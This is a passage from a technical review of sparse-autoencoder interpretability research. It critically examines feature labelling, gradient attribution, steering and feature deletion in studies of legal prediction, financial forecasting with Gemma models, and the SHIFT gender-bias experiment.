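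The results depend on the task. In the tests shown in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, slightly more than random removal did. So even a clear negative result applies only to the task and the part of the model that were tested. Training new probes repeatedly also matters, because a property may survive in other directions after the first is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its full title, which states that single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test".

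Zhang and Ashley did not ask the three models to decide a dispute. They suggest suppressing or amplifying the selected features as a next step.

### Other evidence from legal texts

Very little other work applies SAE features to judgments, contracts or statutes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and summarises findings on multilingual text, retrieval, reasoning, classification and the control of behaviour, but not on law. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu intervene on a model's judgements of what is permissible, but through its neurons rather than SAE features.

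Two studies that did not use autoencoders examined what legal predictions rely on. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. They then used a method related to amnesic probing to erase legal concepts that experts had marked in the cases. No erasure made a statistically significant difference to the predictions, and they concluded that the model was not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

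This evidence is weaker than it seems. For 11 of the 20 concepts about the right to a fair trial, the probe had an F1 of zero on the test cases even before the erasure, so there may have been nothing to erase. The test was also small. Accuracies for these concepts move in steps of about three percentage points, as they would with 32 cases, and a test of that size could easily miss a real effect.

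Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, changed the input instead of the model's activity. In one of their cases, Andy chases a man with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly, and Bob then kills the man with a shovel. They hid different combinations of phrases and recorded how the model's score for convicting Andy of assault changed. If $v$ is that score, the joint effect of two phrases $a$ and $b$, beyond what each contributes separately, is

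$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers had marked which phrases should matter. "With an axe" should count towards Andy's conviction, but "with a shovel" should not, because Bob used the shovel. Over half of the effects found were unreasonable by this standard, even when the model gave the correct judgment. The standard is strict, since a joint effect counts as unreasonable if it involves even one phrase about the wrong person. Text with missing phrases is also unlike what a court would write. Still, the models' scores depended on acts by the wrong defendant. A feature labelled "use of a weapon" would be active on both the axe and the shovel, and its label would not show that the model had counted Bob's shovel towards Andy's conviction.

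## Tracing a model's financial forecasts to labelled features

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* tries to identify the internal features behind a language model's own financial forecasts. Hiding phrases in a legal case can show which words affect a model's answer, but not which features are involved. Five researchers from MIT, Yale, ESSEC and the University of Melbourne released the first version of the paper in 2025. The November 2026 version has a new way of labelling features and many new experiments.

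The researchers used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a version of Gemma-2-9B that Google trained to follow instructions, with a dictionary of 131,072 features at layer 20. The model read news articles and forecast whether each of 14 economic variables, such as employment or the S&P 500 share index, would rise or fall. The researchers compared these forecasts with surveys of people, as the economist Leland Bybee had done with an earlier model. For 13 of the 14 variables, the correlations with the surveys were broadly similar to Bybee's.

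### A fixed list of topics

These researchers started with 46 descriptions, such as Leverage, Monetary Policy and Risk Aversion, and looked for features to match, the reverse of most labelling methods. They sorted the descriptions into five themes: Corporate Finance, Macro-Finance & Economics, and three others covering financial markets, investing and risk management. They had GPT write short phrases on each topic in the style of a financial journalist, then ran the phrases through Gemma.

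Let $A_{k,j}$ be the average activation of feature $j$ on the phrases for topic $k$. The method first measures how far this exceeds the feature's average over all $K = 46$ topics, and sets negative differences to zero:

$$\widetilde{A}_{k,j} = \max\Big(0,\; A_{k,j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'} A_{k',j}\Big)$$

Dividing by the total over topics gives each topic's share of the feature's above-average activation. The score is that share multiplied by the activation:

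$$s_{k,j} = A_{k,j}\,\pi_{k,j}, \quad \text{where } \pi_{k,j} = \widetilde{A}_{k,j}\Big/\sum_{m=1}^{46}\widetilde{A}_{m,j}$$

Each feature goes to the topic where it has the highest score. To remove features that respond to too many topics, the researchers computed the entropy of the shares:

$$H_j = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k \pi_{k,j}\log \pi_{k,j}$$

This entropy is 0 when one topic has the entire share, and it rises towards 1 as the shares even out. The researchers kept features with an entropy below 0.6, a generous limit. Equal shares for $n$ topics give an entropy of $\log n/\log 46$, so a feature spread evenly over nine topics passes with 0.57, and one spread evenly over ten just fails with 0.601. Within each topic, they kept the highest-scoring features that together made up 80% of the total score. This left 7,278 features, 5.6% of the dictionary, or about 158 per topic.

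The procedure compares financial phrases only with other financial phrases. Three invented features show what can go wrong:

| Feature responds to | Activation on Risk Aversion phrases | Activation on each other topic | Activation on hiking advice | Entropy | Score for Risk Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' caution only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Caution of any kind | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
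| Nearly all text | 10.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.5 |

The feature for investors' caution and the feature for any caution get the same score because the list of topics doesn't include one like hiking advice, which would activate only the second. The feature that responds to nearly all text gets the highest score. Its average over the 46 topics is about 10.01, so only Risk Aversion is above average, and the formula gives the feature a perfect specificity score for a difference of half a point.

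The entropy limit gives some protection against this. If a feature's activation varied randomly around 10, about half the topics would be above average, the entropy would be about 0.74, and the researchers would drop the feature. But a small systematic difference between topics would be enough for it to pass. Phrases about gross domestic product (GDP) may contain more percentages than phrases about corporate governance, and a feature for percent signs could then be labelled a GDP feature.

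The study's main steering experiments use a feature that the researchers labelled "Risk Aversion" and Neuronpedia labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Neuronpedia's label could also be wrong, but it comes from general text, so it could reflect uses outside finance. The difference may not matter much for an experiment about cautious investors, but it matters more if someone sees "Risk Aversion" in a list of features that contributed to a forecast and concludes that the model applied a concept from finance.

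The researchers tested their labels by giving the model the request "Give me 3 finance/economic concepts without explanation" and strongly amplifying each topic's top three features, one at a time. Amplifying the Derivatives features made the model produce words such as "option" and "straddle", and amplifying the Governance features made it produce "board" and "succession". The words fitted the topic in nearly every case, a kind of support that few labels have.

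However, the request already specifies financial concepts, so a feature for caution in general would probably produce financial words for caution. Asking for "3 concepts" would better show whether the features themselves are financial. The test also covers at most 138 of the 7,278 features.

### From a forecast to a feature's contribution

To estimate how much each feature contributed to a forecast, the researchers multiplied its activation by a gradient. The quantity they explain is the log-odds of the two possible answers:

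$$L = \log\frac{P(\text{increase})}{P(\text{decrease})}$$

The model computes each probability by exponentiating a logit and dividing by the same total, so $L$ is the difference between the two logits.

Activation times gradient is a straight-line estimate of how far $L$ would fall with the feature off at one token. Adding it up over the tokens gives the feature's estimated contribution, where $f_{j,t}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$:

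$$C_j = \sum_t f_{j,t}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_{j,t}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_{j,t}} = \mathbf{d}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t}L$$

For example, suppose the model gives "increase" a probability of 0.6 and "decrease" 0.3, so $L = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A feature labelled CAPEX (capital expenditure, such as spending on buildings and machines) is active on three words of the article:

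| Word | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| factory | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| delayed | 2 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| expansion | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.38 |

By this estimate, switching the feature off would lower the log-odds of "increase" from 0.69 to 0.31, which is a drop in probability from 67% to 58% if we count only the two answers.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes as the activation falls to zero. Suppose the later layers respond to the activation on "expansion" only up to 3, and each unit up to that point adds 0.2 to $L$. At an activation of 10 the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, but switching the feature off would lower $L$ by 0.6. The estimate can also be too high. If the first 8 units have no effect and each further unit adds 0.2, the estimate is $10 \times 0.2 = 2.0$, five times the true effect of 0.4.

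A method called integrated gradients avoids both errors by averaging the gradient over the whole path from zero. If $g(u)$ is the value of $L$ when the activation is $u$, the contribution becomes

$$f\times\frac{1}{f}\int_0^f g'(u)\,du = g(f) - g(0)$$

which gives 0.6 and 0.4 in the two examples. It takes more computing, because it needs the gradient at many points. It also allows a simple check, since the contributions of all the features should add up to the total change. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, the researchers accepted a result only if the sum was within 1% of the actual change in the model's loss.

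The gradient-based estimate, which takes less compute, still seems useful for single features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared predicted effects with the actual effects of removing one feature at a time from four models, including Gemma-2-9B. Predictions based on gradients had the right sign far more often than predictions based on probes.

The effect of removing many features together is harder to predict. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies how removing features at one layer affects those at the next, and gives a limit on the prediction error that grows with the square of the size of the change. A topic in the financial study has about 158 features, so the sum of their separate contributions may be far from the effect of removing the whole topic. Switching off all of a topic's features and repeating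 the forecast would measure that effect directly.

### What the theme shares measure

The researchers combined the features' contributions into scores for topics and themes. For forecasts of real nonresidential investment, which is mainly what businesses spend on buildings and equipment, the Corporate Finance theme made up 61% of the total, led by the topics Investments and CAPEX. Forecasts of the interest rate on AAA bonds, the safest corporate bonds, drew most on Financial Markets & Instruments, especially Fixed Income, and forecasts of consumption drew most on Macro-Finance & Economics. The model read the same news for every forecast, so the differences in scores come from the questions it was asked.

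These shares cover only the labelled features' contributions, leaving out the reconstruction error and the other 123,794 features, which make up 94% of the dictionary. If the labelled features made a tenth of all contributions, Corporate Finance's share of the total would be about 6%. The excluded features probably include many for negation, numbers and dates, which could easily affect a choice between "increase" and "decrease". The 61% is evidence that the model relied more on features labelled Corporate Finance than on those of the other four themes, but not that corporate finance accounts for most of the forecast.

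The shares also depend on how the researchers drew up the list. Within a topic, each feature's weight is proportional to its labelling score, and the weights add up to one, so a topic doesn't score higher just because it has more features. But the invented feature that responds to nearly all text would have more than twice the weight of the one for investors' caution. If a theme's score is the sum of its topics' scores, splitting one topic into two similar ones would also raise the theme's share without any change in the model.

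Some of the match between questions and themes may come from the wording of the questions. A question about investment contains the word "investment", which may activate investment features regardless of the article's topic. Asking the same questions with unrelated articles would show how large this effect is.

To map single articles, the researchers removed it by subtracting each question's average activity across a year's news. One map uses a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article about the bank BNY Mellon losing an exchange-traded fund client. When the question was about the S&P 500, Passive Investing had 12% of the remaining activity. When it was about employment, Human Resources had 15%. The question therefore seems to change how the model processes the same article. But the researchers point out that these maps show only activation, not a feature's effect on the answer.

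### The model's stated reasons

The researchers also compared the attribution with the reasons the model gave for its forecasts and found that the two matched only in part. They call this a "stark disconnect" and conclude that the model's explanations are an unreliable guide to its reasoning.

The mismatch between the model's explanation and the attribution shows that at least one of them is incomplete, but not which one. The model writes its explanation after the forecast, and may produce what an economist would be likely to say. The attribution covers only one layer and 5.6% of the features, and assumes that gradients stay constant. An explanation that cites monetary policy could be accurate even if most of the effect went through features outside the list.

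Agreement between the model's explanation and the feature attribution would also be weak evidence that either is correct, because a question about bonds would push both towards Fixed Income. Researchers could learn more by editing the article. Suppose interest rates are the main factor in the model's explanation, but employment is the main factor in the attribution. Researchers could remove only the sentences about interest rates, then only those about employment, and compare how much the forecast changes.

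### Steering an investor towards caution

The researchers support their case with other evidence as well as attribution. Their labels predict which words a feature brings out, and the themes with the largest shares are ones an economist would expect for each question. Amplifying a feature also moves the model's choices in the direction its label suggests. Labels unrelated to their features would be unlikely to do well on all three tests, and few other studies of financial text have tested features in so many ways.

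In the main steering experiment, the model chose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US government bonds. The researchers added the direction of the Risk Aversion feature at every token of the prompt and recorded the probability of each choice. As they increased the strength, probability shifted smoothly from the fund to the bonds. When they instead told the model to be 1%, 2% or 3% more risk-averse, the probabilities jumped. They also jumped when the researchers gave such instructions to GPT-5.5, a much larger model. The results were similar for a choice between a startup and a municipal bond fund. The strengths set for one wording of the original question worked almost as well for two other wordings.

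Some of the smoothness comes from how the researchers set the strength. They aimed at a series of evenly spaced probabilities and calculated the strength needed to reach each one. If $L(0)$ is the log-odds of the safer choice without steering, $\pi_t$ is the target probability and $g$ is the change in log-odds per unit of steering, the strength is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\log\dfrac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} - L(0)}{g}$$

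Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability of choosing Treasuries, and the target is 60%. The log-odds have to rise from −1.39 to 0.41, an increase of about 1.79. If $g$ is 0.02 for the Risk Aversion feature, the strength is about 90. For a recipe feature with a $g$ of −0.01, the formula gives a strength of about −179. If the straight-line estimate held, steering away from recipes would also raise the probability to 60%.

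A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents risk aversion. Comparing its $g$ with those of other features, or steering matched controls at the same strength, would be more informative. In the appendices, the researchers vary the investments, wording, step size and model, but they report no run with a random or non-financial feature.

The researchers did run a different kind of control, a question in which risk aversion should not matter. The model chose between two equally risky projects, one with a higher net present value (roughly, the present value of its future income minus its costs). Steering never changed the model's choice of the better project. The written instruction to be more risk-averse did change the choice when it was strong enough, and activity in the Capital Budgeting features fell at the same time. The researchers found the same general pattern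 with other prompts and decisions.

This is good evidence that steering at these strengths doesn't simply confuse the model. It is weaker evidence that the feature has no influence on the decision, because steering can shift a confident model toward the worse project without changing its choice. If the log-odds of the better project start at 6 and steering lowers them by 1.8, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Measuring the change in log-odds would detect this effect even when the choice stays the same.

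The researchers also found that the written instruction changed many unrelated features, while steering changed the others much less. If they measured the features at the same layer where they steered, part of this difference is built in. Adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$ to the activity changes the encoder's weighted sum for another feature $i$ by

$$\alpha\;\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

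which is small for most features, because most directions overlap little. A random direction would also look well isolated by this measure. An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, has already passed through 20 layers. Comparing the two at a later layer would be fairer, since the rest of the model would have had a chance to react to the steering.

### Correcting a forecast and reducing optimism

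Only the forecast for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills didn't match Bybee's results. During the 2008 financial crisis, professional forecasters expected the rate to fall, but the model forecast a rise. Its output attributed the rise to a "flight to safety", in which investors rush to buy government debt, although such a rush would normally push the rate down. When the researchers amplified the feature most strongly associated with Quantitative Easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds to lower interest rates, the model forecast a fall and its explanation referred to the central bank's response.

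The feature can change this forecast. But the researchers knew the right answer and chose a feature that should lead to it, so the result doesn't show that the original error came from neglecting the central bank. A feature that lowered every interest-rate forecast would have produced the same result. They could test this with news from 2005, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates. If the same steering made the model forecast a fall in that case too, it would be lowering forecasts in general rather than correcting an error.

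In another experiment, the model classified short news alerts about companies as positive or negative. It called 67.6% of them positive, although only 48.7% of the alerts in the sample preceded a rise in the company's share price during the trading day. Steering with a feature for positive sentiment lowered the positive share to 58.4% or raised it to 77.4%, depending on the direction of steering, so the feature's effect fit its label well. Steering downwards also raised the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the model's answers from 4.24 to 4.51, whereas telling the model to be less optimistic lowered the ratio below 4.24.

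With downward steering, the alerts that the model still called positive preceded larger gains. Raising the probability an alert needs to count as positive might have the same effect without steering. If the researchers raised it until only 58.4% of alerts qualified, those would be the alerts the model was surest about. But if the portfolio ranks alerts by probability, a stricter standard wouldn't explain the higher Sharpe ratio, because the ranking would stay the same. In that case, steering must have improved the ranking by changing the order of some alerts.

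### Predicting returns with a separate classifier

The economic forecasts, investment choices and news classifications are the language model's own answers. To predict share returns, however, the researchers fitted a separate model to the features' activations on company news. A portfolio based on all 7,278 labelled features had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for dense embeddings, which are lists of numbers taken directly from the language model's activity. A portfolio based on only the 50 most predictive labelled features had a ratio of 3.84.

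So the researchers could discard 94% of the dictionary and still do better than with dense embeddings, which is an advantage for anyone who wants labelled inputs. But the comparison doesn't show that the features' financial content caused the improvement. The researchers could test this by fitting the same kind of model to 7,278 features from the rest of the dictionary with similar activation frequency and strength. They report no comparison with random or non-financial features in the main text or appendices.

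For the 2025 version of the study, the researchers used existing labels from Neuronpedia. They ranked all the features by how well they predicted returns, took the top 5,000 and grouped them into 17 clusters by the wording of their labels. They then fitted one logistic regression to each cluster alone and another to everything except that cluster. The table gives the Sharpe ratios for seven clusters. These ratios aren't comparable with those in the November version, which uses a different selection of news.

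| Cluster | Features | Sharpe ratio with this cluster alone | Fall in Sharpe ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 features | 5,000 | 5.51 | |
| Finance/Corporate | 164 | 5.14 | 0.38 |
| Scientific Jargon | 226 | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Finance/Markets | 399 | 4.89 | 0.42 |
| Punctuation and Symbols | 762 | 4.65 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare | 295 | 4.55 | 0.28 |
| Legal | 253 | 3.87 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | 240 | 3.81 | 0.54 |

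Features with scientific labels predicted returns about as well as features with labels about financial markets. All 5,000 features had already proved useful for predicting returns, so this isn't a comparison with random features. Some scientific labels may also be relevant to returns, since the results of a drug trial can move a company's share price.

The legal features predicted returns quite well alone, but leaving them out reduced performance by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Other features evidently carried much the same information, and the regression used those instead when the researchers refitted it. The fall of 0.05 therefore doesn't measure how much the legal features contributed to the original predictions.

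The researchers caught a label artefact in the punctuation cluster. Most of the cluster's labels mention programming, but when the researchers looked at the texts behind them, they found that the features responded to punctuation, which is common in computer code. With a fixed list of financial topics, they would not have had the programming labels as a clue, because a punctuation feature would either fail the entropy test or get the name of a financial topic.

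The ten most predictive features in the November version include some labelled Unemployment and GDP, which is odd for news about individual companies. These features may respond to layoffs or percentage changes, but a list of financial concepts is unlikely to include "percentage changes" as a topic.

### A model that describes its own features

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in the Barclays study *Beyond the Black Box*, instead had Gemma-2B label its own features. They prompted the model for the meaning of the word "X" while amplifying one feature at that word's position, and the model wrote a definition that reflected the feature. They repeated this for all 16,384 features in the dictionary.

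The model's description of feature 471 includes "credit, or financial risk associated with an entity". Its definition of feature 2691 begins "To give, yield, or produce" and later refers to introducing or promoting something. Tatsat and Shater list both as features related to finance, but the only financial word in the second definition is "yield", which also has an everyday meaning. The problem here is the researchers' choice of category, not the model's description.

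These definitions are more trustworthy in one respect than the reasons a model gives for a forecast. Amplifying the feature produces the definition, so the definition is evidence of how the feature can affect the output. Like other labels based on outputs, it may not describe the texts that activate the feature.

Tatsat and Shater also used existing Neuronpedia labels. The 15 top features they selected for financial text include one labelled as concerning cholesterol-lowering drugs and another labelled as concerning website administration. Readers can at least see from such labels that the feature or its label needs checking. If the labels had come from a fixed list of financial topics, the same features might have been called Revenues Growth or Governance, and readers would not have noticed a problem.

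A decision tree was trained on feature activations from news headlines to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. The features most important to the tree had labels about places, financial terms and stock ticker symbols. Because the tree makes the prediction rather than Gemma, the importance of the ticker feature doesn't show how Gemma would answer a question about the stock. The feature may also be a proxy for the kind of company or news service whose headlines include ticker symbols.

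Tatsat and Shater also tested how amplifying feature 471 affected Gemma's own answers. They had Gemma rate statements from very positive to very negative, according to what each implied about a company's financial health or its ability to repay its debts, and compared its ratings with people's. When they amplified the feature, the number of very positive statements that Gemma classified correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral statements that it wrongly called somewhat positive fell from 132 to 36.

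Tatsat and Shater report better results in all five categories, which is evidence that amplifying the feature doesn't simply push the model towards positive answers. But the direction of the largest change is surprising. Amplifying a feature for credit risk might be expected to make the model's answers about borrowers more negative, yet it made the model more likely to answer "very positive". The feature may represent judgements of creditworthiness in general, good or bad. Or the gain may have little to do with credit, and amplifying a feature for share prices or strong opinions might have produced it too. Tatsat and Shater compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

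## Deleting and amplifying features to test their effect

Tatsat and Shater showed that amplifying the credit-risk feature changes Gemma's ratings of companies. To find out whether the feature affected the original ratings, they would have had to delete it on statements where it was active. A changed rating would show that the original rating depended on the feature in that context.

### Necessity and sufficiency

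Deleting a feature tests whether it is necessary for a prediction about a given text, while amplifying it tests whether a stronger activation is sufficient to change the prediction for the same text. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a language model rejects loan applicants only if they have both missed payments and a low income. Deleting the feature for missed payments turns a rejection into an approval for an applicant with both problems. But if an applicant has a high income and no missed payments, the model still approves them when the same feature is amplified.

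| Deleting the feature | Amplifying the feature | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The answer depends on the feature, and more of it would have a further effect |
| Changes the answer | No change | The feature works only together with something else, or its effect has reached a ceiling |
| No change | Changes the answer | The model didn't use the feature here, or another feature made up for the loss |
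| No change | No change | The feature is irrelevant here, or both tests missed its role |

Neither deleting nor amplifying a feature shows that its label is right. A feature labelled "missed payments" might respond to any bad news about money, such as a costly divorce. Under either description, deleting the feature should change the decision on an application with missed payments. To distinguish the two, researchers can delete the feature on an application that mentions a costly divorce but no missed payments. If the decision changes, the label is wrong. Amplification is even less informative about the label, because it adds the feature's direction to texts that didn't activate the feature.

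### What to compare a deletion with

A researcher who deletes a feature usually encodes the model's activity, sets one activation to zero and decodes the result. This changes two things at once, because the rebuilt activity differs from the original even when every feature is left in place. Let $\phi(\mathbf{u})$ be the logits the model produces when the activity at the chosen layer is $\mathbf{u}$. Hoang and colleagues measure the effect of removing feature $j$ as

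$$\Delta_j = \phi\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) - \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Both terms use the rebuilt activity $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so they differ only in the feature. Suppose the log-odds of approving a loan are 1.0 with the original activity, 0.4 with the rebuilt activity and 0.3 with the rebuilt activity minus the feature. Deleting the feature therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.1. Comparing 0.3 with 1.0 would instead give a drop of 0.7, of which 0.6 is due to the autoencoder's errors.

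The alternative is to add the reconstruction error back after the deletion, which leaves the original activity minus the feature:

$$\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Restoring the autoencoder's error keeps the model closer to its normal operation, so this method suits questions about an answer the model actually gave. But the error may contain part of the concept that the autoencoder missed, and deleting the feature won't remove that part.

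Hoang and colleagues restored the error when they tested whether small sets of features mattered for four tasks in Gemma-2-2B. In one task, each prompt linked pairs of trigger words to an answer, for example "produce" and "smell" to "find". The model had to give the answer when a pair turned up among unrelated words. For each task they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, and deleted them all together at the last token. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before the deletion was 100%. As matched controls, they deleted 20 other sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength. These are the results for a Top-K autoencoder:

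| Task | Features deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Average accuracy after control deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching trigger words to an answer | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Deleting nine features almost destroyed the model's ability to match trigger words, while deleting nine similar features as a control lowered performance by about six percentage points. Deleting the selected sets also did more damage than deleting the controls in the two other kinds of autoencoder tested, though in one of them the difference was less than three points. This is strong evidence that the nine features together matter for the task, but it doesn't show that each of them is necessary. The experiment also didn't test any labels,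 because the researchers chose the features by how regularly they were active.

Matching control features on frequency and strength may not be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks GPT-2's features by how much deleting each one raises the model's prediction loss. The top 50 raised it by an average of 0.0966. The researchers then excluded features aligned with the single direction along which the model's activity varies most. These were at most 4% of the features in use, but the new top 50 raised the loss by only 0.0130. A feature that carries some of this direction may affect predictions about almost anything. If a feature labelled "legal terms" were one of them, deleting it could change a forecast for reasons unrelated to law, and comparing it with a control feature that lacks this alignment wouldn't reveal the problem.

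### One feature, many effects

Deleting a feature can affect the output differently from one text to the next. At the feature's own layer, deletion always removes the same direction, scaled by the activation, but later layers combine that change with the rest of the text. A statement such as "this feature lowers the forecast" may therefore not hold for every text.

Hoang and colleagues measured how much it differs. They deleted a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded each change in the logits. They then scaled every change to length 1, so that only its direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ remained, and averaged the similarity of all pairs:

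$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$$

The average similarity between pairs of effects is 1 if all the effects point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. If two effects are identical and a third is their exact opposite, the similarities are 1, −1 and −1, and their average is −1/3. The average of the three effects themselves would still point in the same direction as the two identical ones, so a researcher who reported only that average would miss the reversal.

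Few features had effects in a consistent direction. The researchers made 239 selections of features for the four tasks above, across three autoencoders. Only three selections had effects that mostly pointed one way, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. Of the rest, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the researchers' categories. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy, because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

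The researchers also examined features involved in recalling which country a city is in, since features tied to facts might behave more regularly. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 (about one in 400) had effects in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually a few directions. For 14 features, the effects lay along a single line but pointed in opposite directions in different contexts.

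These figures describe effects on the whole vocabulary, so they don't refute a claim about a forecast, which may depend on only two tokens, "increase" and "decrease". A feature could have scattered effects on the other tokens and still lower the log-odds of "increase" on every article. But researchers would have to check this article by article. If the feature lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on 60 articles and raises them by 0.5 on 40, its average effect is −0.1. It would then be true that the feature lowers the forecast on average, but this would be the wrong explanation for 40 of the 100 companies.

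### Deleting what people judged irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues set out to fix a classifier that had learned the wrong thing, using only people's judgements of what its features represented. This experiment, called SHIFT, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether feature descriptions identify the factors behind a model's decisions.

A linear classifier trained on the activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answer matched the person's gender (professor for a man,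 nurse for a woman) 87.4% of the time.

The researchers used attribution to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's predictions. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they deleted it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies, and set them to zero inside the language model.

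| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted on people's judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features deleted using the balanced test data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

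A classifier that ignored gender would match a person's gender 50% of the time. Deleting the features that human judges chose brought the classifier close to this without using the balanced data. It also predicted profession as well as when a procedure used that data to delete the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender. If the judges' descriptions of the features had been mostly wrong, they would have deleted features for profession and kept features for gender, and accuracy would probably not have risen by 27 points.

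The judges saw evidence of each feature's effects as well as the texts that activated it, which is much more than a reader of a table of labels has. They were also the researchers, so they knew that gender was the problem. And they deleted 82% of the features, so even a random choice of 55 would have removed most of the gender features. A random choice would also have removed most of the profession features, which should have hurt accuracy, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The result supports the judgements as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular one of the 55 was correct.

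Later versions mostly leave the people out. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, selects the features automatically and scores the result as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after deletion}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced training}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

which is the share of the lost accuracy that deletion recovers. The original experiment would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes another version, which deletes between 1 and 200 features chosen for their role in detecting gender. These are tests of whether an autoencoder separates gender from profession. They no longer test whether anyone can recognise the difference from a description.

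In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated SHIFT on larger models, and deletion alone improved accuracy much less. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 70.8% to 77.1% in Gemma-2-9B, gains that would score about 0.13 and 0.25. But the match with gender fell to 51.6% and 52.8%, so the deletion had removed the bias.

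The two percentages together help explain this. If $P$ is the percentage of professions predicted correctly and $G$ is the percentage of predictions that match the person's gender, accuracy is $P + G - 50$ on male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern in the training data, and $P - G + 50$ on female professors and male nurses, who don't. This assumes that Yin and colleagues measured the match with gender as the original study did.

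| Model | People who fit the pattern, before and after deletion | People who don't, before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 99.3% → 92.5% | 24.5% → 84.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99.1% → 74.4% | 40.1% → 71.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% → 79.9% | 42.6% → 74.3% |

In the Gemma models, deleting the features made the classifier much more accurate on female professors and male nurses but less accurate on everyone else. Either the deleted features also carried information about profession, or the classifier's weights no longer suited the altered activity. When Yin and colleagues retrained the classifier after the deletion, accuracy rose to 94.2% and 96.0%, which suggests that the weights were the problem and that the activity still contained plenty of information about profession. The retrained classifier's predictions still matched gender about 52% of the time, even though gender predicted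 every answer in the training data. This is good evidence that the deleted features had carried most of the usable information about gender.

However, retraining produces a different classifier, so a bank that wanted to know why its model rejected an applicant would have to use the result from before retraining.

### Features that detect and features that promote

Labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature, while steering depends on what the feature does afterwards. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature is good at both. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and calculated

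$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For a token ranked near the top, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the rise in that token's probability.

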